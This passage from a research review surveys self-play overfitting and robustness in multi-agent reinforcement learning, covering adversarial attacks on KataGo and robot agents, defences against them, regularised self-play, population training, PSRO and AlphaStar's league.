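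The attack worked better against some agents than others. In a sumo game, an attacker that falls over loses, so the attackers learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three self-play agents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle its attacker. Against the other two, the attackers won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. When four-legged robots with fewer joints played the same game, the attackers did much worse. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes, though other differences between the robots' bodies could also explain the result.

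Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when the researchers trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying flat on the ground to trip the runner.

Gleave and colleagues distinguish this weakness from the overfitting that Lanctot and colleagues measured in Laser Tag, because the robot agents could beat a range of opponents, not just the ones they trained with. The robot agents also differ in this way from self-play agents in Hanabi, which fail with partners that are not trying to make them fail. But the attack shows that self-play had not reached an equilibrium, since an equilibrium policy would have kept its guaranteed score against the attacker.

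### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots might have been vulnerable only because they were worse than people at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a network trained by self-play with a search through possible future moves. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move, and with 4,096 visits it plays much better than the best humans.

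The attacker also searched ahead, but it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little at first from losing every game to a superhuman program, so it trained against an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A rule against passing early stopped this attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

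Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the program with that rule in place, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before it lost the ring.

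Both attackers lose to amateur players. This creates a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Some earlier work had suggested that such cycles become rare among highly skilled players, but a tournament between strong programs would not have found this one, because the attacker isn't a strong player. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before, although people had used KataGo heavily since 2019.

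The ring attack can also beat other copies of the program. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should never beat a superhuman program. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program, when the replica had 800 search visits.

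### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo using only 32 visits. But after training against the defended networks for about half as much again as its original training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

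Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One used nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and retraining the program. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The second figure in this table comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

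| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo-style program's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, after training through all nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
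| Nine rounds | Ring, without training in earlier rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, without training in earlier rounds | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, the program gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating a position forbids this. The program's network had received information about which moves the rule forbids, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the mistake.

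The defences made attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, the program learned to beat each attacker it trained against, and finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. But new attackers still succeeded by changing the size or position of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, which a human player can handle easily, so the program had not learned a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become safe after training against enough different attacks, but their experiments did not show this.

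### How far is self-play to blame?

Self-play could easily miss a weakness like this, because a copy of the agent evaluates positions with the same network. If KataGo misjudges a ring of stones as safe, its copy does too and has no reason to attack the ring. The copies share this mistake much as two Hanabi agents share a convention, but the mistake helps neither copy.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the vision transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) complicates this explanation. To save computing power, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained their full-size Go networks on a million games between strong human players instead of through self-play. In a test based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the ring attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against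 their convolutional network and 23.91% of the time against a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers.

The weakness therefore doesn't require self-play. Human games probably contain few large rings under attack, so networks trained on those games have the same gap in their training data. The architecture also seems to matter, but Ju and colleagues tested their networks on existing games, not against an attacker trained to beat them. Every defence that Tseng and colleagues tried did much better in the first kind of test than in the second.

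### Losing to a random opponent

An agent can also lose its ability to beat very weak opponents. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, built a game in which two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and paint the tiles they stand on. They can also lock a tile so their opponent can't take it back. Whoever has the most tiles after 250 steps wins. The two agents had separate networks and trained against each other at the same time. Singh tested one of them against an opponent that acted at random.

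| Training games | Wins against co-trained opponent | Wins against random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | About 50% | 73.5% |
| 12,000 | About 50% | 21.6% |

Two random players each win half their games, so by the end the trained agent was doing much worse than if it had moved at random. This didn't show in its results against its training opponent, because both agents had changed together.

Singh describes the final pair as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow policies. An equilibrium policy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even against every opponent, so this description can't be right if the agents were rewarded only for winning. But they also earned 0.5 points for each newly locked tile, so two locks added as much as the 1-point bonus for a win, and both agents could collect these points. The collapse may therefore be partly due to the rewards, and not only to the opponents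 the agents played.

To prevent the collapse, Singh replaced the second agent with the random policy in 20% of training games. After 12,000 games, the first agent's win rate against the random policy averaged 77.1% over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. Win rates for individual seeds ranged from 55.7% to 93.9%.

This is good evidence that a little variety can stop an agent from forgetting how to play a weak opponent, but it doesn't show broader competence, because the test opponent was the same random policy the agent had faced in training. Winning 77% of games against random moves is also a low standard, and Singh did not test the agents against people, agents from other runs or a trained attacker.

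The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run. Singh reports p < 10⁻⁷ for the improvement, but this calculation treats 21.6% as a known constant. If runs without the random opponent vary as much as runs with it, p is about .002, which is still fairly strong evidence that the change helped in this game. Repeating the original training with more seeds would show how often the collapse happens.

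One of Singh's agents trained with the random opponent but without rescaling its observations to a common range. At one stage it won between 97% and 100% of its recent training games, but only 12.6% of its test games against the random policy. Singh attributes this to faster overfitting. But a fifth of the agent's training games should have been against that policy, so an agent that won nearly all its training games should have been able to beat it. Another plausible explanation is a mismatch between the training and test code.

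### When self-play does well

Rudolph and colleagues provide the best evidence that self-play can work in competitive games. They wrote programs that calculate exploitability exactly for five games with 6 million to 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart). One was Liar's Dice, in which players bid on dice but can see only some of them. The other four were versions of noughts and crosses and the connection game Hex, played on 3 × 3 boards where players can't see their opponent's moves.

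The researchers compared seven algorithms in about 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three were general-purpose policy gradient methods in self-play: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). Three others came from game theory. NFSP learns best responses to an average of past policies; PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced, learns best responses to mixtures of earlier policies; and ESCHER minimises regret. The seventh, R-NaD, is a more specialised form of self-play. The researchers tested each algorithm with 50 randomly chosen settings per game and three seeds per setting. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the first stage would not decide the result.

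The three general-purpose methods were the least exploitable overall and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in some cases but usually did worse. The general-purpose methods also matched or beat the game-theoretic methods in direct play. The table shows MMD's average return against the three game-theoretic methods, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
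|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

In a check against earlier results, MMD reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. If there are no draws, an exploitability of 0.20 means that a worst-case opponent wins 60% of games. With at least half of its settings, PSRO scored 0.99 or more in both games, which means it would lose almost every game to such an opponent. The comparison is biased towards MMD because PSRO's figures include bad settings as well as good ones, but only about a tenth of PSRO's settings scored below 0.79 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe or 0.75 in Abrupt Dark Hex.

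Regularisation, which discourages a policy from becoming too extreme, seems to be what makes these methods work. At each step, MMD chooses the policy π that maximises

average of q(A) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ).

Here q(A) is the estimated value of action A, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The second term pulls the new policy towards a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing uniformly at random. The third term keeps the new policy close to the current policy πₜ, so that play changes gradually. PPO and PPG have similar features, including a bonus for random play.

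The pull towards random play counteracts cycling, but it also moves the final policy away from the exact equilibrium. In Schmid's two-action example, the first player should choose A two thirds of the time. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the first player chooses A only 57% of the time at the regularised equilibrium, and a worst-case opponent wins an average of 0.28 per game. With α = 0.1, the first player chooses A 66% of the time, and a worst-case opponent wins an average of only 0.02. A weaker pull gives a better final policy here, but training may never settle if the pull is too weak.

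Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results when the bonus for random play had a weight between 0.05 and 0.2. Common software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. Researchers may therefore have underrated self-play in earlier comparisons because they used settings designed for single-agent problems.

The result is stronger evidence than a failed attack would be, because the exact calculation covers every possible opponent. Its main limits are the short training and the choice of games, four of which are very similar. Methods that learn a sequence of best responses must solve a new learning problem for each one, so 10 million steps may not be enough for them. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one version of each game-theoretic approach, and they note that all the methods seemed to keep improving with longer training. They don't claim to have proved that general-purpose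 self-play is better everywhere.

### Solly and Liar's Poker

*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) tested regularised self-play in a small version of Liar's Poker. Each player has a private hand of three digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either making a higher bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands or challenging the last bid. If all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can make one more. The final bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and otherwise pays each of them one unit.

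Solly, an agent trained with a version of R-NaD, won 48% of 100 two-player hands against elite humans and 44% of 1,000 against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. That opponent gained about 0.12 units per hand, so it had found a weakness, but a much smaller one than attackers found in KataGo.

In the three-player game, the researchers trained an attacker against two frozen copies of Solly. The attacker could gain at most 2 units per round, by winning every round with a successful bid. It gained about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly became harder to exploit even though R-NaD is only guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player games.

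Dewey and colleagues describe these scores as lower bounds. Each attacker trained for one million steps, while Solly had played billions of hands, so the attack used less than 0.1% as much experience. An attacker with a network four times as wide did no better, which suggests that network size wasn't the limit, but a longer or different attack might still win more. The three-player test used only one attacker at a time, so it doesn't measure how much Solly would lose to two opponents working together. The relaxed player loses that way in MacQueen and Wright's game Offense-Defense.

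### What separates the cases

Coverage is an obvious difference, since an agent can visit a substantial share of the important situations in three-digit Liar's Poker, but self-play in Go reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. The first defence by KataGo's developers also supports this explanation, because starting a very small share of games from ring positions was enough to stop the original attacker. But coverage depends on which situations the network treats as similar as well as how many it has trained on. KataGo trained on many rings and still failed when the stones inside them had a new shape.

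Regularisation may explain some of the difference between Singh's results and those of Rudolph and colleagues. Singh's agents used PPO with a random-play bonus of 0.01, well below the range that worked best for Rudolph and colleagues. Players in Territory Paint Wars move simultaneously, so the game belongs to the broad class that Rudolph and colleagues studied. A larger bonus might have prevented the collapse without any random opponents, but Singh did not test this. It is less clear that more regularisation would help in Go, where players see the whole board and don't need to randomise to be safe. Regularisation would have to work there mainly by making the program visit more varied positions.

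The studies also used very different opponents. KataGo plays very well against ordinary opponents but very badly against an attacker trained to beat it, so a single measure of its strength would be misleading. The gap between Solly's results against people and against its attacker is much smaller. Singh's agent failed against an opponent that wasn't trying to win. So did some of the robot agents in a penalty shoot-out, which lost 30% to 50% of games to goalkeepers that moved at random or not at all. These last two cases most resemble the failures of cooperative agents, because nobody had to search for an opponent that would expose the weakness.

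## Does training in a population reduce it?

Training in a population, where an agent has several partners or opponents instead of one, usually reduces overfitting. How much depends on how the other agents are trained. They may learn alongside the agent or finish training before it meets them, and in competitive games some may train specifically to beat it. Researchers often call all of these approaches population-based training, but the term also refers to an unrelated method that uses a population to tune hyperparameters.

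### Agents that learn together

In population play, several agents start from different seeds and train at the same time, and each game pairs two of them at random. Strouse, McKee and colleagues point out in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that, in a common-payoff game, this encourages the agents to play the same way. They can therefore still come to rely on a private convention, despite their different seeds.

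Suppose that in the three-action game, eight agents in a population of ten play action 1 and two play action 2. When paired with a random member of the population, an agent earns an average of 2(0.8) − 2(0.2) = 1.2 from action 1, 1 from action 3 and −1.2 from action 2. The two agents playing action 2 therefore learn to switch, and all ten settle on action 1. A second population that starts with the opposite majority settles on action 2. Agents then score 2 with members of their own population and −2 with members of the other, just as they would if the two conventions had come from separate self-play runs.

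A fair cross-play test must therefore pair agents from separate populations, and ten agents from one population count as one run. Strouse and colleagues trained only one population of 32 agents and tested five of its members, so their population-play results don't show how much populations differ.

In practice, the agents don't become identical. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced a measure of how differently the members of a population behave, called expected action variation. For two agents in the same state s, it takes

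½ · Σ |π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s)|, summed over all actions a,

and averages this over many states and pairs of agents. The result is 0 if all the agents choose each action with the same probability and 1 if no two of them ever choose the same action. If one agent goes left 70% of the time and another goes left 20% of the time, and both otherwise go right, the difference in that state is 0.5.

Larger populations had more action variation in all four games that McKee and colleagues tested. But this measure counts every difference in actions, even when agents take equally good routes to the same pot. A population can therefore have high action variation while all its members share a convention.

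### Partners that have stopped learning

Strouse and colleagues propose a two-stage method called Fictitious Co-Play. First, 32 agents train separately by self-play, each from its own seed. The researchers keep three checkpoints (saved copies) of each agent: one from before training, one that earns about half the final score, and one from the end. Second, a new agent trains with partners picked at random from these 96 checkpoints. The checkpoints no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

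In the three-action game, about half the finished partners would play action 1 and half action 2. Either action would average about 0 with them, so the new agent would learn to play action 3, which always earns 1. This requires enough partners. Four independent partners all share a convention one time in eight, and the new agent would then adopt it too. With 32 finished partners, a convention scores higher than action 3 only if at least 25 of them share it, which happens about one time in 500. Untrained partners make conventions even less attractive, because action 1 averages only a third of a point with a partner that chooses at random.

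An Overcooked game lasts for hundreds of steps, so an agent can watch its partner and adjust. Training with early self-play checkpoints gives it practice with partners that are slow, clumsy or in the way. These checkpoints require no extra training, since each self-play run produces them anyway.

Strouse and colleagues compared Fictitious Co-Play with self-play, population play and the method of Carroll and colleagues, which trains an agent with a model that imitates people. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with all three kinds of unfamiliar partners they tested in the five standard kitchens. The table shows how the average number of soups delivered per game changed when they removed the early checkpoints or gave the training partners different kinds of neural network.

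| Test partner | Full method | No early checkpoints | Varied networks | Varied networks, no early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The full method has an advantage in the last two rows because the new agent trained with the same kinds of partners, produced from other seeds. The first row is a harder test because nothing in the agent's training imitated people.

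The researchers also varied the number of seeds while keeping all three checkpoints of each partner. The scores below are again for play with the model that imitates people.

| Partner seeds | Training runs, including the new agent | Soups delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9 | 9.1 |
| 16 | 17 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 33 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 65 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 129 | 10.8 |

Four seeds with early checkpoints did much better than 32 seeds without them (8.4 soups against 4.7) and took less than a sixth as much training. Partners with varied skill therefore helped more than additional partners with independent conventions. This fits the finding by Gessler and colleagues that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap in the standard kitchens. The same may not hold in Hanabi, where conventions matter more.

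### Results with people

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with partners from every method. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other kind of agent (p < .001 for each comparison). Removing the early checkpoints again made the agents much worse. People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents, but their preference over agents trained on human data was only just significant (p = .047). The analysis accounts for differences between people but not between training runs, so these figures understate the true uncertainty.

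The behaviour of Fictitious Co-Play agents suggests why they did better. People stood still for much of the game. Agents trained by self-play or population play had rarely trained with partners who did this, but Fictitious Co-Play agents had. They spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because they got stuck less often. They also used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

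Every agent trained for a billion steps, so Fictitious Co-Play needed about 33 billion steps in total and population play about 32 billion. The difference between these two methods therefore comes from how they used their populations rather than from extra training. The comparison with self-play is less equal because a self-play agent trains for only a billion steps in total, though training it longer would not undo its conventions.

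Strouse and colleagues found that population play did significantly better than self-play. Carroll and colleagues had found that training in a population didn't help agents play with people, but their population had only three agents, which Strouse and colleagues suspect was too few to keep any variety.

### Games where a population doesn't help

McKee and colleagues tested population play in four games. Each population had one to eight agents in most games and up to 16 in Capture the Flag. The researchers trained each population on a single map until its rewards stopped rising, then mixed agents from different populations.

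| Game | Players | Effect of a larger population |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Six, with partly conflicting interests | None detected |
| Traffic Navigation | Eight, avoiding collisions | None detected |
| Overcooked | Two, with a shared reward | Higher rewards |
| Capture the Flag | Two teams of two | Higher ratings |

In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 with one agent to 936 with two, 1042 with four, 1123 with eight and 1145 with 16. By the chess rating formula, the population of 16 would beat the single agent about 91% of the time. Adding the second agent produced nearly half the gain, and it also produced the largest improvement in Overcooked.

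HarvestPatch players collect apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Lanctot and colleagues had also found almost no loss between runs in an apple-collecting game, so there was probably little overfitting to reduce. The Traffic Navigation result is more surprising, because the players have to avoid one another in narrow passages. With eight players, self-play may already produce enough varied encounters. McKee and colleagues trained only five populations of each size in these two games, so they could have missed a small benefit.

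### Measuring whether co-players matter

It would be useful to know in advance whether a population is worth its cost. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, propose a measure called the level of influence. Suppose Alice is the agent we want to train and Bob is the other player. If R is Alice's reward, φ is Alice's policy and θ is Bob's, then the level of influence is

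average of KL(P(R | θ, φ), P(R | φ)) over φ and θ.

Here KL compares the probability distribution of Alice's rewards when we know Bob's policy with the distribution when we don't. The level of influence is therefore how much we learn about Alice's reward by finding out Bob's policy.

In the three-action game, if Alice always plays action 3, the level of influence is 0, because she earns 1 with any partner. If Alice always plays action 1, and half the possible Bobs play action 1 and the other half play action 2, then Bob's policy determines whether Alice scores 2 or −2, and the level of influence is one bit, or 0.69 nats. The measure depends on Alice's policy as well as the game, so Bob could seem unimportant just because Alice plays cautiously.

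Chen and colleagues estimated self-play overfitting with agents from short self-play runs. In their four games, players collected two kinds of resources and then received a payoff based on what each had collected. The payoffs came from Chicken, Pure Coordination, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and each game had four maps. On each map, they compared self-play with populations of three and five by testing the agents against four checkpoints from another self-play run.

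Training in a population tended to help more on maps with more influence. The correlations were 0.99 in Chicken, 0.94 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.87 in Stag Hunt and 0.86 in Pure Coordination. Only the correlation for Chicken is significant at the 5% level, because with four maps a correlation has to exceed 0.95. One unusual map, which had obstacles, accounts for part of the pattern, since it gave the smallest benefit in all four games and had the lowest or joint lowest influence.

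The researchers then tested whether the measure could guide how they divided 120 million training steps among the four maps of each game. An equal division gave each map a population of three. The guided division gave the most influential map a population of five and the least influential one a single self-play agent. Average scores improved significantly in every game except the Prisoner's Dilemma.

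Measuring influence took 30 million additional steps, which weren't used for the equal division. An estimate that needed only 10 million led to similar results, so the advantage probably isn't all due to the extra steps. But the significance tests treat games between the same few agents as independent, and establishing how reliable the method is would take more training runs.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

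PSRO, short for Policy-Space Response Oracles, builds a population one policy at a time. Lanctot and colleagues describe the steps as follows:

1. Give each player one policy, such as choosing actions at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's choices are whole policies, and calculate a mixture of policies for each player.
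4. For each player, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents from the current mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose PSRO starts both players with a policy that always plays rock. The best response is paper, which is added to the population. In the game with only rock and paper, the equilibrium is for both players to choose paper, so the next policy is scissors. Self-play might then have gone back to rock, but PSRO still has paper in its population. The equilibrium with all three is to choose each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture.

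The rule in step 3 determines which training method PSRO becomes. If the mixture always puts all its weight on the newest finished policy, PSRO becomes a series of best responses that can cycle. Equal weight on all past policies gives fictitious play, and an equilibrium mixture gives double oracle. Lanctot and colleagues wanted policies that would also work with opponents outside the equilibrium, so they gave every policy in the population at least a small weight.

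This can matter in cooperative games too. In the three-action game, the best response to a random partner is action 3. If the next mixture puts all its weight on action 3, all three actions earn 1 against it, and PSRO could add either convention. If the mixture keeps even a little weight on the random policy, action 3 is the only best response.

PSRO takes a lot of computation, because each new policy has to be trained from scratch and the payoff table grows quickly. Ten policies per player give 100 combinations with two players and 100,000 with five. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also developed a parallel version that trains a fixed number of levels together and needs no table. The large reduction in joint-policy correlation in Laser Tag came from this version.

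In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version were less exploitable than NFSP early in training but more exploitable by the end. Both won more than NFSP against a fixed set of weaker opponents, probably because they had learned to take advantage of many kinds of mistake. In the short training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO remained highly exploitable. Researchers are still trying to train PSRO with fewer samples, as in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), and to improve it in other ways, as in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

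### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, AlphaStar, learned in a population that included agents whose job was to find weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call this a league. It regularly saves copies of its agents as permanent opponents and has three kinds of learner:

- Main agents are the ones that the researchers want to make strong. They spend 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past members of the league. The rest are against opponents they have forgotten how to beat and past exploiters.
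- Main exploiters train against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against all past members to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

A main exploiter restarts from a network that imitates human players after it finds a weakness or runs out of time. League exploiters restart this way a quarter of the time.

When a main agent plays past opponents, it chooses the harder ones more often. If x is its chance of beating an opponent, it chooses that opponent with a probability proportional to (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 1 and the agent beats three opponents 100%, 90% and 50% of the time. It never plays the first, plays the second in a sixth of these games, and plays the third in the other five sixths. Ordinary fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents equally often, would waste a third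 of the games on the first.

AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. The league was only part of the reason. All its agents started by imitating human games, and imitation alone put the program above 84% of players. Adding exploiters to the league did help in shorter experiments on one map. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1540, which rose to 1693 with main exploiters and to 1824 with league exploiters as well. The fuller leagues had more agents to train, so they probably also used more computation.

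Another experiment varied the main agents' opponents. Self-play alone gave a rating of 1519, the weighted choice of past opponents alone gave 1273, and an equal mixture gave 1540. The mixture was only slightly stronger on average than self-play alone, but agents trained by self-play alone were more likely to forget how to beat some earlier version. Removing self-play reduced performance much more, as it did for COLE in Overcooked.

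The saved agents also formed many cycles like rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted the cycles in which each agent beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents had mostly kept improving, while the exploiters had learned narrow strategies that beat some opponents and lost to others.

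AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But an agent can also look safe because its attackers are weak. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes exploiters that pursue specific goals and are much better at spotting weaknesses than AlphaStar's. AlphaStar also played humans anonymously, but Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how well people could exploit it through repeated play.

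### The cost of a league

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. Few other teams could repeat this. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow the same design while processing training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) cites another league that achieved comparable results with a smaller network but still needed 144 graphics processors and about 13,000 ordinary processors for 57 days.

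Bairamian and colleagues try to make the exploiters learn faster. In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the main agent is good for its exploiter, so at each step they reward the exploiter for reaching positions that the main agent's network rates as bad for the main agent. In noughts and crosses and Connect 4, exploiters with this extra reward learned much faster than ordinary ones.

This could make some weaknesses harder to find. KataGo's network, for example, rated its position as winning until shortly before the ring attack succeeded, so a reward based on that rating would have discouraged an exploiter from setting up the attack. Bairamian and colleagues give the extra reward only a small weight because the main agent's ratings can be wrong, but it would still help the exploiter least where those ratings are least accurate.

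### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

AlphaStar's design has many parts, which makes it hard to tell how much a population alone would improve an agent's robustness. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler design. One main agent trains against n opponents, and each opponent trains only against the main agent. The opponents differ only in their seeds, and all the agents train for the same number of steps. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main agent and trained a new attacker against it.

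The experiments used a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which an agent loses a point when its opponent hits it. Each training method produced five main agents, trained for 25 million steps, and each agent then faced three new attackers. Against self-play agents, attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to start winning. Training against 80 opponents almost doubled that number, and populations of 20, 40 and 60 generally gave smaller improvements.

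Training 81 agents instead of one takes 81 times as many steps, or about 2 billion in total. The defender's extra training made the attacker train for about 15 million more steps, but attackers that kept training still won on average.

When attackers trained for longer, the self-play agents even seemed safer. After 20 million steps, attackers got worse against them but kept improving against the agents trained in populations. Czempin and Gleave think this is because training against the self-play agents was less stable. That instability gives the agents little protection, since an attacker could save its best version and use that.

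The self-play agents also varied widely, and some were hard to exploit. The researchers could have used the same 2 billion steps to train 40 self-play agents, attack each one for 25 million steps and keep the most robust. Comparing that agent with one trained against 80 opponents would show whether the population was worth the computation.

The second game, Simple Push, needed a much smaller population. Each player tries to be closer than the other to a target, which is one of two landmarks. Only one player knows which, so the other has to infer it from the opponent's movements. Attackers couldn't outperform the ordinary self-play opponents until the researchers let the players send each other one of 50 symbols at each step. The symbols don't affect the score, so an ideal player would ignore them, but the attackers could use them to confuse the player who didn't know the target.

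Training that player against just two opponents solved most of the problem, but took three times as much computation as self-play. Attackers then needed at least as much training as the player to outperform ordinary opponents, and even with twice as much, their advantage was small. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 were no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, or that a player needs very little variety in its opponents to learn to ignore the symbols. The number of opponents an agent needs may therefore depend more on how many different strategies a game has than on how many positions it has.

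### Varied co-players in the prisoner's dilemma

In mixed-motive games, varied co-players can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a Google study, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1.

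The learning agents played half their games against other learning agents and half against simple random strategies. Each random strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learning agents remembered the whole game so far but were not told what kind of player they were facing. Agents trained with either of two algorithms, the standard A2C or a new one that predicts how the game will continue, learned to cooperate with other learning agents.

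To see what caused this, Weis and colleagues made two changes separately. The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the random strategies, and also when they kept those strategies but told each agent at the start who its co-player was. Meeting varied co-players was therefore not enough, because the agents also had to work out during the game whom they were playing with.

Removing the random strategies also changed the data that the new algorithm learned from before training began, which makes its result harder to interpret. But A2C had no such change, and it also learned to defect.

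In Weis and colleagues' explanation, an agent that faces many unknown strategies learns to adjust its play during the game, which lets another agent exploit it. Suppose an exploiter practices what game theorists call extortion, by defecting after its co-player defects and cooperating 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates. Over many rounds, a co-player that always defects earns about 0 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. An adaptable co-player therefore learns to cooperate, although the exploiter then earns 1.4.

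The researchers tested each step of this explanation. They first trained an agent only against random strategies and confirmed that it adapted to its co-player within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. Finally, they trained two extorting agents together. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and with the new algorithm they ended up cooperating. With A2C, a standard algorithm, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to defection. A2C did learn to cooperate in the full experiment.

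The random strategies need no training, so this population takes much less compute than one made up of other learning agents. But it solves mutual defection, which is a different problem from self-play overfitting. The cooperative agents could still have learned habits that work only with agents from their own training run, such as a particular way of recognising another learning agent. Pairing agents from different seeds would test for this.

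## Does making the partners deliberately diverse help more?

Fictitious Co-Play relies on different seeds to produce different partners, but two seeds can lead to the same convention. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in a game where two agents score by meeting at any of four landmarks. They trained five sets of four self-play agents and recorded where each agent usually met its own copy. One set covered all four landmarks and three sets covered three. In the remaining set, all four agents chose the west landmark, so a learner trained with that set would never need to go anywhere else.

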